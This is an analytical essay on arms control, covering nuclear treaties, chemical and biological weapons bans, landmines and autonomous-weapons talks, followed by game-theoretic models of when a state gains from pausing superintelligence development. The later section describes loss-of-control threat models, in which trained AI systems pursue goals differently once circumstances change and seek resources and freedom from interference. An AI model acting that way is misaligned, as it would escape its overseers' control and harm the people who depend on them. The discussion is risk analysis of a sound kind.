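The most important gap in SALT I was that it limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries were learning to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. The American Minuteman III carried three, so 550 of them counted as 550 launchers but had 1,650 warheads. Missiles with several warheads also make striking first more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and needs two warheads to destroy a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker would use all 1,000 missiles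 to destroy 500 silos. With three, it could destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and have 333 left.

Schelling and Halperin would have wanted to ban multiple warheads for that reason, and the two governments discussed a ban in 1970. The United States, which had already tested its system, proposed to ban testing and deployment, with on-site inspections. The Soviet Union, which had not, proposed to ban production and deployment but allow tests. Each proposal would have preserved the advantage of the side that proposed it. Satellites also could not detect what was inside a missile's nose cone, so the agreement allowed the number of warheads to grow.

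A second agreement, SALT II, set lower ceilings in 1979 and limited missiles with multiple warheads. The Senate never approved it, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, but both sides largely observed it until 1986.

The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846. Moscow accepted the unequal cuts because they removed the greater danger. The American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory in roughly ten minutes, while the Soviet missiles aimed at Europe could not reach the United States. Moscow would have refused the treaty if it had judged relative gains only by counting missiles.

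The treaty held for about two decades. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. It also withdrew because China, its main rival in Asia, had never joined and was building large numbers of the missiles that the treaty barred the United States from having. The head of the American Pacific Command told Congress in 2017 that about 95 per cent of China's land-based missiles would have broken the treaty's limits.

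According to the Quincy Institute, New START let the United States and Russia each deploy up to 1,550 long-range warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. Each could have up to 800 launchers, including those not in use. The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, and the two sides carried out 328 before the pandemic stopped them in 2020. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying that it could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies were working for Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Both countries said they would still keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

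The treaty limited what the United States deployed. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that each of the 14 American missile submarines carries 20 missiles instead of the 24 it was built for, 56 fewer in total. Under earlier agreements, the Air Force had planned to cut each Minuteman III to one warhead, and TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that the Air Force is ready to put more back if ordered. Returning the roughly 400 missiles on duty to three warheads each would add about 800 warheads.

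New START did not limit stored warheads. The Stockholm institute SIPRI estimates that in January 2026 Russia had about 5,420 warheads in total and the United States about 5,042, according to LB.ua's *РФ і Китай нарощують ядерні арсенали* (2026). Only about a third of each total was deployed, 1,796 for Russia and 1,770 for the United States. (These figures exceed the treaty's limit of 1,550 mainly because it counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.) Both sides could therefore deploy more warheads quickly once the limit was gone.

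### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year if Washington did the same, but President Trump did not accept, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). American and Russian officials agreed in Abu Dhabi that they should start talks soon. Axios reported that they had also discussed observing the limits informally for at least six months, but the Kremlin said any extension would have to be formal. Six months later there was still no dialogue, and a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026) that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

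Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their declaration repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but it contains no limits or dates (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would have to comply with it (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The next day the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China too (Kommersant, *Рябков*, 2026). So as of December 2026, no treaty limits the number of nuclear weapons that the United States, Russia or China may deploy.

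The moratorium on test explosions has lasted longer. The last Soviet test was in October 1990 and the last American one in 1992, and China and France stopped in 1996. That year the UN General Assembly adopted a treaty to ban all nuclear explosions, including those underground. It has never come into force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first. The United States and China signed but did not ratify; India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, as Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare* reports.

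The major powers have refrained from nuclear testing for some thirty years without a treaty in force. The United States has an interest in maintaining this freeze because it has carried out 1,030 tests and China only 45. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025) for *Experts* expected that new American tests would lead other countries to test as well, which would let them catch up. The other powers accepted the freeze partly because they had finished the tests they most needed.

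In October 2025 Trump said the United States would resume nuclear testing to be on equal terms with Russia and China, but his energy secretary then said the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions. Russia has said it would respond if the United States tested. None of the five recognised nuclear powers has openly tested since, and North Korea's 2017 test is the last known test by any country, according to Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*.

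The dispute over hidden tests has returned, however. Washington accuses China of a secret decoupled test in June 2020. China calls the charge completely unfounded and a pretext for American testing, according to Thanh Niên's *Mỹ thử nghiệm nổ ngầm dưới lòng đất với mục đích gì?* *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the United States recently set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn what such a test would look like from outside.

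Monitoring is much better than it was in 1963. Robert Floyd, head of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's organisation, told Черненко in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* that it has completed more than 90 per cent of a planned network of 337 stations and laboratories, 32 of them in Russia. But its inspectors can visit a suspicious site only once the treaty is in force. Until then, the organisation may be unable to determine what caused a tremor that its network detects.

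### Two rivals or three

China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, of which SIPRI counts only 34 as deployed. American officials expect it to have about 1,000 by 2030. China has always refused to join the United States and Russia in three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is so much smaller than theirs. Washington and Moscow would not accept an equal ceiling at China's current level, and a freeze at current numbers would make China's inferiority permanent. Germany was in a similar position when it rejected Churchill's proposed naval holiday.

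A third power also makes parity harder to define. Suppose the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China together, and Russia wants as many as the United States and China together. Each would then need to exceed the other by at least the size of China's arsenal, which is possible only if China has no warheads. Russia complicates the count further by asking for Britain and France to be included.

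The American case against renewing New START is that it did not cover China's build-up or Russia's short-range weapons. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, argued in February that a treaty with only one nuclear rival was "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections*. China has built about 320 new missile silos. If American planners want to be able to hit each with two warheads, they need 640, which is 41 per cent of the warheads New START allowed, and they still have to deter Russia with the rest. The two rivals might also act together, or one might exploit a war with the other. Opponents of renewal add that allies in Europe and Asia could doubt American protection and build their own bombs.

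The argument for more warheads is much weaker if the United States only wants to be able to retaliate, because submarines at sea can do that without matching every silo. Whether 1,550 warheads are enough therefore depends on what the United States wants to do with them. Adding warheads aimed at Chinese silos would make China's deterrent less secure and give China a reason to build more, which is the security dilemma again. Russia would respond too. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, warns that without limits and information both sides will plan for the worst case.

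Accepting Russia's offer would have done the United States little harm for a year, because the cap would also have limited Russia and the United States could have prepared to reload its missiles and submarines in the meantime. The lack of inspections is a harder objection to answer, because satellites could count Russian missiles but not the warheads on them. SALT I had the same problem. A ten-year treaty would need inspections to resume, and Russia has refused them since the war in Ukraine began.

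China might accept more modest measures. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that all three powers notify each other before launching missiles. The United States and Russia already do this, as do China and Russia, and China voluntarily notified the United States of test launches in 2024 and 2026. The same analysis cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China would probably stay below New START's ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it filled every launcher it has. China could accept that ceiling without giving up anything it plans to build. The United States would at least gain a limit on a build-up that now has none, although China could still add warheads under it.

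## Do states give up only the weapons they do not need?

States mostly give up weapons they value little, or want only as long as a rival has them. Sceptics of moratoria go further and say that treaties last because they require so little. If they are right, long compliance with past treaties is hardly any evidence that rivals would comply with one that required a real sacrifice.

### The objection from shallow treaties

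By the mid-1990s some political scientists and lawyers had found that governments usually keep their treaties, even when nobody threatens to punish violations. They concluded that punishment hardly matters, and that most breaches come from vague wording, weak administration or unforeseen changes. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept the finding but reject the conclusion, because governments choose which treaties to sign.

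They compare the mistake to that of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras rehearse 75 per cent less than before, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. Both groups make about the same number of mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music.

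Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. In their model, two countries would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without an agreement. As a treaty cuts tariffs further, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

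They find little depth in most American arms agreements since 1945. SALT II, for example, would have let the two superpowers' nuclear arsenals grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington naval treaty, which they regard as the most ambitious arms agreement ever made, also had the most violations. They admit that the INF Treaty and the first START treaty, which cut long-range warheads by about 40 per cent, look like exceptions, but doubt that either was as deep as it seems, because the Soviet Union, which would otherwise have kept the weapons, was about to collapse.

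Their argument depends on the states being in something like a prisoner's dilemma, and they concede that it loses its force if few important treaties involve one. In a stag hunt, where each state prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, a treaty could greatly change what both states do and still need no punishment. Each state would "need" the weapon without the treaty but not with it.

The objection can also become impossible to refute, since anyone can claim that a state never really needed a weapon it gave up. A fair test is how the government regarded the weapon before giving it up, for instance whether it had paid for the weapon, stored it and planned to use it.

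### Gas in the Second World War

Apart from a few incidents, neither side used poison gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War, although it was a useful weapon and all the main powers held stocks of it. Gas had caused more than a million casualties in the First World War. Germany had also produced about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies did not have. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a comparison of past attempts to limit weapons, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) point out that even the threat of gas helps an attacker, because soldiers in masks see badly, breathe with difficulty and shoot less accurately.

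The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited using gas but not possessing it. Britain, France and the Soviet Union had declared that they would stop observing it if an enemy broke it, and the United States had not ratified it, so the law alone explains little of their restraint.

Fear of retaliation explains more of the restraint in using gas during the Second World War. In May 1943 Otto Ambros, a German industrial chemist, wrongly told Hitler that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too. The next month President Roosevelt promised that the United States would not use gas first but would answer any gas attack in kind. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military planners to consider gassing German cities. They advised against it because Germany would retaliate and gas was unlikely to decide the war. This fear did not protect victims who could not retaliate. Italy used gas in Ethiopia, Japan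 used it in China, and Germany murdered millions of people with it in its camps.

But enemies could also retaliate for air raids and attacks on merchant ships, and restraint in both collapsed. In *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), Jeffrey Legro, an American political scientist, tried to explain why gas was different. He found that armed forces pushed for the weapons that suited their idea of how to win. Britain's air force believed in bombing and Germany's navy believed in submarines, so both pressed for fewer restrictions. The German army wanted fast-moving attacks and associated gas with trench warfare, and the British army did not much like gas either. Both armies prepared poorly for gas warfare as a result, and had little reason to start it.

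Legro's account partly supports the sceptics, since he argues that armies gave up a weapon they did not want. However, the armies disliked gas because of their habits and doctrines, and had not shown that it would fail. The account also fits badly with Britain's 1940 plans to spray mustard gas on any German troops who landed on its beaches.

Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) asks why anyone treated gas as a special weapon when high explosives and fire killed at least as cruelly. Price traces the taboo to the Hague conference of 1899, where governments banned shells designed to spread poisonous gas, which no army yet had. Germany got around the wording in 1915 by releasing gas from canisters. After the ban, officers could fire ordinary shells on their own authority but needed permission from political leaders to use gas, and fewer of them planned for it. American forces did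 not use gas against Japanese troops in the caves of Iwo Jima in 1945, although planners had proposed it and Japan could hardly have struck back at American cities.

The use of gas against the Ethiopians and the Chinese, who could not retaliate in kind, suggests that the taboo was weak without the fear of retaliation. But that fear limited the use of gas better than it limited bombing, probably because the rule against gas was clearer. According to Scharre and Lamberth, Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he expected Britain to respond in kind, which it did after German aircraft hit central London by mistake. A bomber aiming at a permitted target can miss, whereas an army has to decide to use gas. The taboo may therefore have helped self-interested governments too, by giving them a simple rule that each could see the other keeping.

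### Biological weapons without inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. He said their effects might be uncontrollable and could include global epidemics.

Nixon's officials also had more selfish reasons for giving up biological weapons. American nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack, so the United States did not need germs to do it. Biological weapons were cheap, and the United States did not want to advertise a weapon that would let poor countries threaten it. Nixon also wanted to quieten critics of his use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that biological weapons could infect people across a very large area, but the United States gave them up because it had nuclear weapons, which were better.

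The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. It provided for no inspections. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

In 1973 and 1974, after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership set up a new and much larger weapons programme, partly inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989.

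This record fits the theory of Downs and colleagues very closely. The United States had destroyed its stocks by 1973, two years before the convention took effect, so compliance required nothing further of it. The Soviet military wanted the weapons, had a good chance of hiding them and faced no clear penalty. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he believed the United States was also cheating until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no programme. Inspections might have weakened that belief much earlier, though they might not have changed what Soviet generals wanted.

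Scientists were observing a moratorium of their own while this programme was starting. In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California, which Soviet scientists also attended, replaced the pause with safety rules for most of the experiments. Nobody is known to have broken the pause, but it lasted only about seven months. Anyone who had cheated would also have had trouble publishing the results, whereas Soviet weapons scientists worked in secret and did not need to publish.

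Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss violations while exposing the secrets of drug companies and of its own defensive research. This is another example of the transparency-security trade-off, which is severe for biological weapons because a small laboratory can be used for either legitimate research or weapons work.

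### Chemical weapons with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, prohibits the possession of chemical weapons as well as their use. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an inspectorate in The Hague, checks compliance and has confirmed the destruction of all the stocks that members declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The United States was the last to finish destroying its declared stocks, in July 2023.

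The figure overstates the treaty's depth. In 1985 Congress had already ordered the army to destroy most of its old chemical weapons, many of which were becoming dangerous to store. But the United States was also starting to make new ones, and it gave these up as it reached agreement with Moscow. American officials had wanted chemical weapons mainly to deter the Soviet Union from using its own. When a weapon serves mainly to deter the same weapon, mutual disarmament removes much of the need for it, as the stag hunt predicts.

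Syria still had uses for gas when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. It joined to avoid American air strikes, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it did not declare everything. In 2017 its air force used sarin again, on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons also blamed it for several chlorine attacks. Scharre and Lamberth write that Bashar al-Assad used gas on his own people without fear of retribution. He did face some, since the United States struck Syrian targets in 2017 and 2018, but his victims had no gas to retaliate with.

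Russia told inspectors that it had destroyed all its chemical weapons by 2017. In 2018 Britain accused it of poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent in Salisbury, and in 2024 the United States accused it of using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops. Russia denies both charges.

The convention lets any member demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but no government did so in the convention's first 25 years. Inspectors can verify that a country has destroyed thousands of tonnes of shells, but they cannot prove that it hasn't kept a small amount of a chemical agent, and a few grams are enough for an assassination. The convention has probably done more against large stocks than against secret or occasional use.

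### Lasers and landmines

In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had deployed them widely. At the time, the US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted model, and a Chinese company was advertising another for sale.

Even so, armies gave up little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers. Scharre and Lamberth note that it allows "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily and can put an enemy out of action almost as well. They also say it is not obvious why blinding a soldier should be worse than killing him. The ban has worked very well, but it is a clear example of a shallow treaty because it is narrow and the banned weapon has a good substitute.

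Landmines are an example of a weapon that became more valuable after states had given it up. The 1997 Ottawa Convention prohibits anti-personnel mines, and more than 160 countries joined it. Russia, China and the United States did not, although the United States gradually stopped deploying such mines and reduced its stocks, as WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the convention that bans anti-personnel mines. They said the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and their forces needed more freedom in choosing how to defend the border. Finland, which has a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, announced the same plan two weeks later. Its leaders pointed out that Russia was using mines in Ukraine. The withdrawals of the three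 Baltic states took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a country at war leave.

These countries had made a real sacrifice. Finland had destroyed more than a million mines after joining the mine ban treaty in 2012. But Russia had never joined, so its neighbours were holding back alone, and their departure is weak evidence of how long rivals keep a limit that applies to both. Even if Russia had joined, Finland might still have left, because mines are useful against infantry whether or not the infantry has mines too.

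Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the convention. Its government argued that leaving would weaken the stigma against mines. Neighbours of the same great power can evidently judge their needs differently, although Norway's border with Russia is much shorter than Finland's.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, for years. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also produced the laser ban. Any of the convention's 128 members can block a decision.

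The forum's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations. About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to the Reuters count in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference instead told a group of government experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

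Russia resisted legal rules on AI weapons hardest. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. *US and Russia resist binding rules on AI weapons* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that the United States argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and proposed five years of talks on a non-binding agreement. Diplomats told the Guardian that the American delegates, unlike the Russians, had looked for a compromise.

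According to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's report, China expressed support for a new protocol, or at least openness to one. China's earlier papers defined the weapons to be prohibited so narrowly that few real systems would qualify. China can also express support without having to give anything up as long as Russia and the United States block an agreement.

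Reports conflict on whether the European powers supported binding rules. WGCU lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for such rules. Cyprus Mail reports that they and Britain proposed negotiations that would leave the legal status open, while Antena 3 counts all three among the opponents of a binding law.

States' positions on a treaty on autonomous weapons mostly follow military interest, since the opponents are among the leading developers of these weapons and armies are already using partly autonomous ones in Ukraine. Supporters could write a treaty outside the current talks, as they did for landmines, but it would not bind the countries that matter most. Rivals that joined would then be bound by rules those countries had not accepted, as Finland was until it recently left the landmine treaty, which Russia never joined.

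### Which features go with success?

Scharre and Lamberth find that a weapon's military value matters most in whether states give it up. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet the nuclear powers keep them because nothing else can do the same job. Horror seems to persuade states to give up a weapon only when it is of modest use or has a substitute.

Clear lines help too. Complete bans on gas or blinding lasers have held better than rules that allowed submarines and bombers to attack some targets but not others. Autonomous weapons have no such line yet, because the same drone may fly with or without a human operator and people disagree about how much human control is enough. For new weapons, Scharre and Lamberth recommend rules based on a weapon's purpose, as in the laser ban, because technical details soon go out of date.

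Ease of checking is less clearly related to success. The chemical ban has inspectors but has been violated several times, while the laser ban has had few problems without any. This doesn't prove inspections useless, because governments insist on them for the weapons they fear most, which are also the ones most worth cheating for. Scharre and Lamberth think that rivals need some way to observe each other, whether through inspectors, satellites or spies. The Soviet biological programme shows the danger of having no effective way to do so.

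They also conclude that whether an agreement is legally binding makes little difference, because states hold back mainly out of fear that rivals will respond in kind. If so, the dispute in Geneva over the word "negotiate" matters less than whether the United States, Russia and China come to fear each other's autonomous weapons more than they value their own.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Scharre and Lamberth count an agreement as successful if states restrained themselves, without always separating what the agreement achieved from what would have happened anyway. A weapon's value is also hard to judge after a ban, because a successful ban can itself make the weapon look worthless. An army that never trained with gas, for example, will find it less useful.

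Even with those allowances, none of these cases shows rivals jointly giving up a weapon that each thought would decide a war. The American and Soviet chemical arsenals are the better precedent for a mutual limit, since each side kept its arsenal largely because the other had one.

| Case | Perceived military value | Inspection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in Europe, 1939–45 | Moderate: all the main powers held stocks | None | Very little use on the battlefield |
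| Biological weapons, from 1972 | Low for the United States, high for the Soviet military | None | The United States complied; the Soviet Union built a large secret programme |
| Recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–75 | Not a weapon; the cost was delayed research | None, but scientists publish their work | No known violations in about seven months |
| Chemical weapons, from 1997 | Modest for the nuclear powers, higher for Syria | Yes | Members destroyed all declared stocks; Syria cheated, and Western governments accuse Russia |
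| Blinding lasers, from 1995 | Low, because dazzlers are a substitute | None | The ban has held |
| Landmines, from 1997 | Low for most members, high for Russia's neighbours after 2022 | Members report on their stocks; no routine inspections | Five members left in 2025–26; Russia, China and the United States never joined |
| Autonomous weapons, talks in 2026 | High | None agreed | Two more years of talks, with the legal status open |

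## When would a pause on superintelligence pay for the state that pauses?

A pause benefits a state when its rival pauses too and the danger of losing control of superintelligence outweighs the benefit of building it first. In some formal models of this choice, self-interest leads to a race, while in others it can sustain a pause. The results differ mostly because the models rest on different assumptions about the danger and the benefit of being first.

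### A danger to the state that builds it

Most weapons, including nuclear warheads, endanger the state that owns them mainly because the enemy may retaliate. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven calls the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence a public cost, because it would fall on the developer and the rival alike. Biological weapons are the closest older case, since Nixon warned that their effects might be uncontrollable, but pathogens can't plan as a superintelligence could.

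Developers train AI systems by rewarding the behaviour they want. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, so a system may act differently once its circumstances change. Even a system that isn't hostile could do harm, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, and people need those resources too. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey the paper cites, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

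The Chair argues that nobody can show by calculation that superintelligence would be safe for its makers, because a system could perform as well as they hoped and still act against them. People who favour a race for superintelligence often compare it to the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the atomic bomb for fear that Germany would do so first. Some physicists on the project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations soon ruled this out, so a bomb that worked as designed endangered only its target.

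### The simplest test

Suppose a state knows that its rival has stopped and is deciding whether to build superintelligence alone. Let the present situation be worth 0, building superintelligence and keeping control of it G, and a catastrophe −D. If the chance of catastrophe is q, the expected payoff from building is

(1 − q)G − qD

Pausing yields 0, so it is better when qD is greater than (1 − q)G, which means that

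q > G/(G + D)

If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, a pause is in the state's interest only when the chance of catastrophe is above 50 per cent. That threshold falls to 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good (D = 9G), and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

The test compares T, the payoff for defecting alone, with R, the payoff for mutual restraint. Below the threshold, T is higher and the states are usually in a prisoner's dilemma, while above it they are in a stag hunt. The formula does not include L, the loss to a state if its rival wins, so fear of a rival's victory is no reason to race if the rival has certainly stopped.

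But L matters as soon as the state has doubts. Suppose each state has an even chance of winning if both build, and the first system to appear settles the outcome for both. If the rival is building anyway, joining the race doesn't change the chance of catastrophe, but it gives the state a chance of winning. Racing is therefore still the best response to a racing rival at any q below 100 per cent.

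With G and L both at 1, D at 9 and q at 20 per cent, the payoffs are R=0, T=−1, P=−1.8 and S=−2.6. By the stag hunt formula, the state should pause if it is more than 44 per cent confident that its rival will. If q falls to 12 per cent, still above the threshold, the state needs to be 81 per cent confident. If q stays at 20 per cent but L rises to 3, it needs to be 62 per cent confident.

People have disagreed strongly about how L compares with D. Katzke and Futerman quote Arthur Compton, a leading physicist on the Manhattan Project, who thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view. A government that believes the slogan will need much more reassurance about its rival, even if it agrees with Compton about how dangerous the technology is.

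### Why survival has to be the goal

A state that cared only about its position relative to its rival would have no reason to fear a catastrophe that destroyed both. Suppose it measures success by its own payoff minus its rival's. The difference is 0 if both states pause, and it is also 0 if both lose D in a catastrophe, since −D − (−D) = 0. Winning puts the state ahead, so if it has any chance of winning, it does better by building while its rival pauses than by pausing too, however likely catastrophe is.

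Few states are that extreme, but under Grieco's formula for relative gains, even a milder form of the same concern raises the threshold. With G and L at 1 and D at 9 again, winning puts a state 2 ahead of its rival, so it is worth 1 + 2k, where k measures how much the state cares about the gap. Catastrophe is still a loss of 9. The threshold rises from 10 per cent at k = 0 to 25 per cent at k = 1 and 70 per cent at k = 10.

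For realists, though, survival comes first, and a state that wants power in order to survive cannot be indifferent to its own destruction.

A state that puts survival first may still decide not to pause. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will develop superintelligence, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. If the United States considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build, because a 10 per cent chance of such an outcome is better than a 20 per cent chance. But if inspections reduced the chance of China developing superintelligence to 5 per cent, the same government should pause, even though the technology would be no more dangerous.

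### Four worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* contains the most detailed model of when self-interest favours a moratorium. It is a preprint that has not gone through peer review, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. In the model, two states each choose either to race or to "pause". Racing brings more speed but a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins, whereas a state that pauses and wins does so safely. Four other quantities affect the choice:

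- **The capability gap** is how far one state is ahead, with 0 meaning that they are level.
- **The winner's advantage (W)** runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of catastrophe (C)** uses a scale on which a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W. Catastrophe is worth −C.
- **Uncertainty (σ)** determines how far the gap decides the winner. When σ is low, even a small lead is nearly certain to win.

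If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of losing is 1/(1 + e^(gap/σ)), where e is about 2.718. Let ℓ be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and r the risk from racing, here 0.15. A state should pause beside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/r)(1 − e^(−r/σ))ℓ − 1

and beside a racing rival if

C ≥ ((1 − r)W/r)(e^(r/σ) − 1)ℓ − 1

If two states are level in a winner-takes-all race, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, each has an even chance of losing, so ℓ = 0.5, and r/σ = 1.5. The first threshold is (1/0.15) × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.59, and the second is (0.85/0.15) × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1 = 8.86. These thresholds and the gap between the states determine which of the model's four worlds the states are in.

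| World | What the states do | Example with W=1 and σ=0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Level states, C below 1.59 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | Level states, C between 1.59 and 8.86 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Level states, C above 8.86 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Gap of 0.2, C at 3 |

When C is 3, two evenly matched states are in the Trust scenario, where each does best if both pause. Each state's payoff is about 0.50 if both pause (R), 0.33 if only the other pauses (T), −0.03 if neither pauses (P) and −0.19 if it alone pauses (S). Each should therefore pause if it is more than 48 per cent confident that the other will.

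If one state has a lead of 0.2, it would win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice. It should pause at any positive C if its rival pauses, and at any C above 1.35 if its rival races. But if the leader pauses, the laggard should still race unless C is above 3.56, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. The leader therefore pauses and the laggard races when C is 3, and both pause when C is 4.

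A smaller prize makes a pause easier. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, the thresholds for level states fall from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. More uncertainty also lowers the thresholds, to 0.76 and 2.16 if σ is 0.2, because extra speed is less likely to decide the race.

### Careful development is not a halt

When both states "pause" in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence. If two evenly matched states both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of a safe win, so R is 0.5. The model therefore describes careful development rather than the halt that supporters of a moratorium usually want.

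This explains why both states might pause even if they do not trust each other. A careful state competing with a racing one still has an 18 per cent chance of winning safely. Its caution therefore cuts the overall chance of catastrophe from 15 per cent to about 12 per cent, which is worth more than the extra chance of victory from racing if C is high enough.

A state that really stopped would have no chance of winning. If its rival raced and won, the chance of catastrophe would be 15 per cent whether or not the state had also raced, so stopping alone would never be in its interest, however large C was. Safe Harmony would disappear, and the states would always need some trust to pause.

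A mutual halt could still be stable. Suppose the status quo is worth 0.5, halfway between a safe win and a safe loss. A state that was sure to win if it broke the halt would expect 0.85 − 0.15C from doing so, so it does better by keeping the halt if C is above 2.33. With C at 3, each state would need to be 81 per cent confident that the other would keep the halt, compared with 48 per cent for careful development. With C at 10, 27 per cent would be enough. A real moratorium therefore needs either more fear of catastrophe or more trust than the published thresholds suggest.

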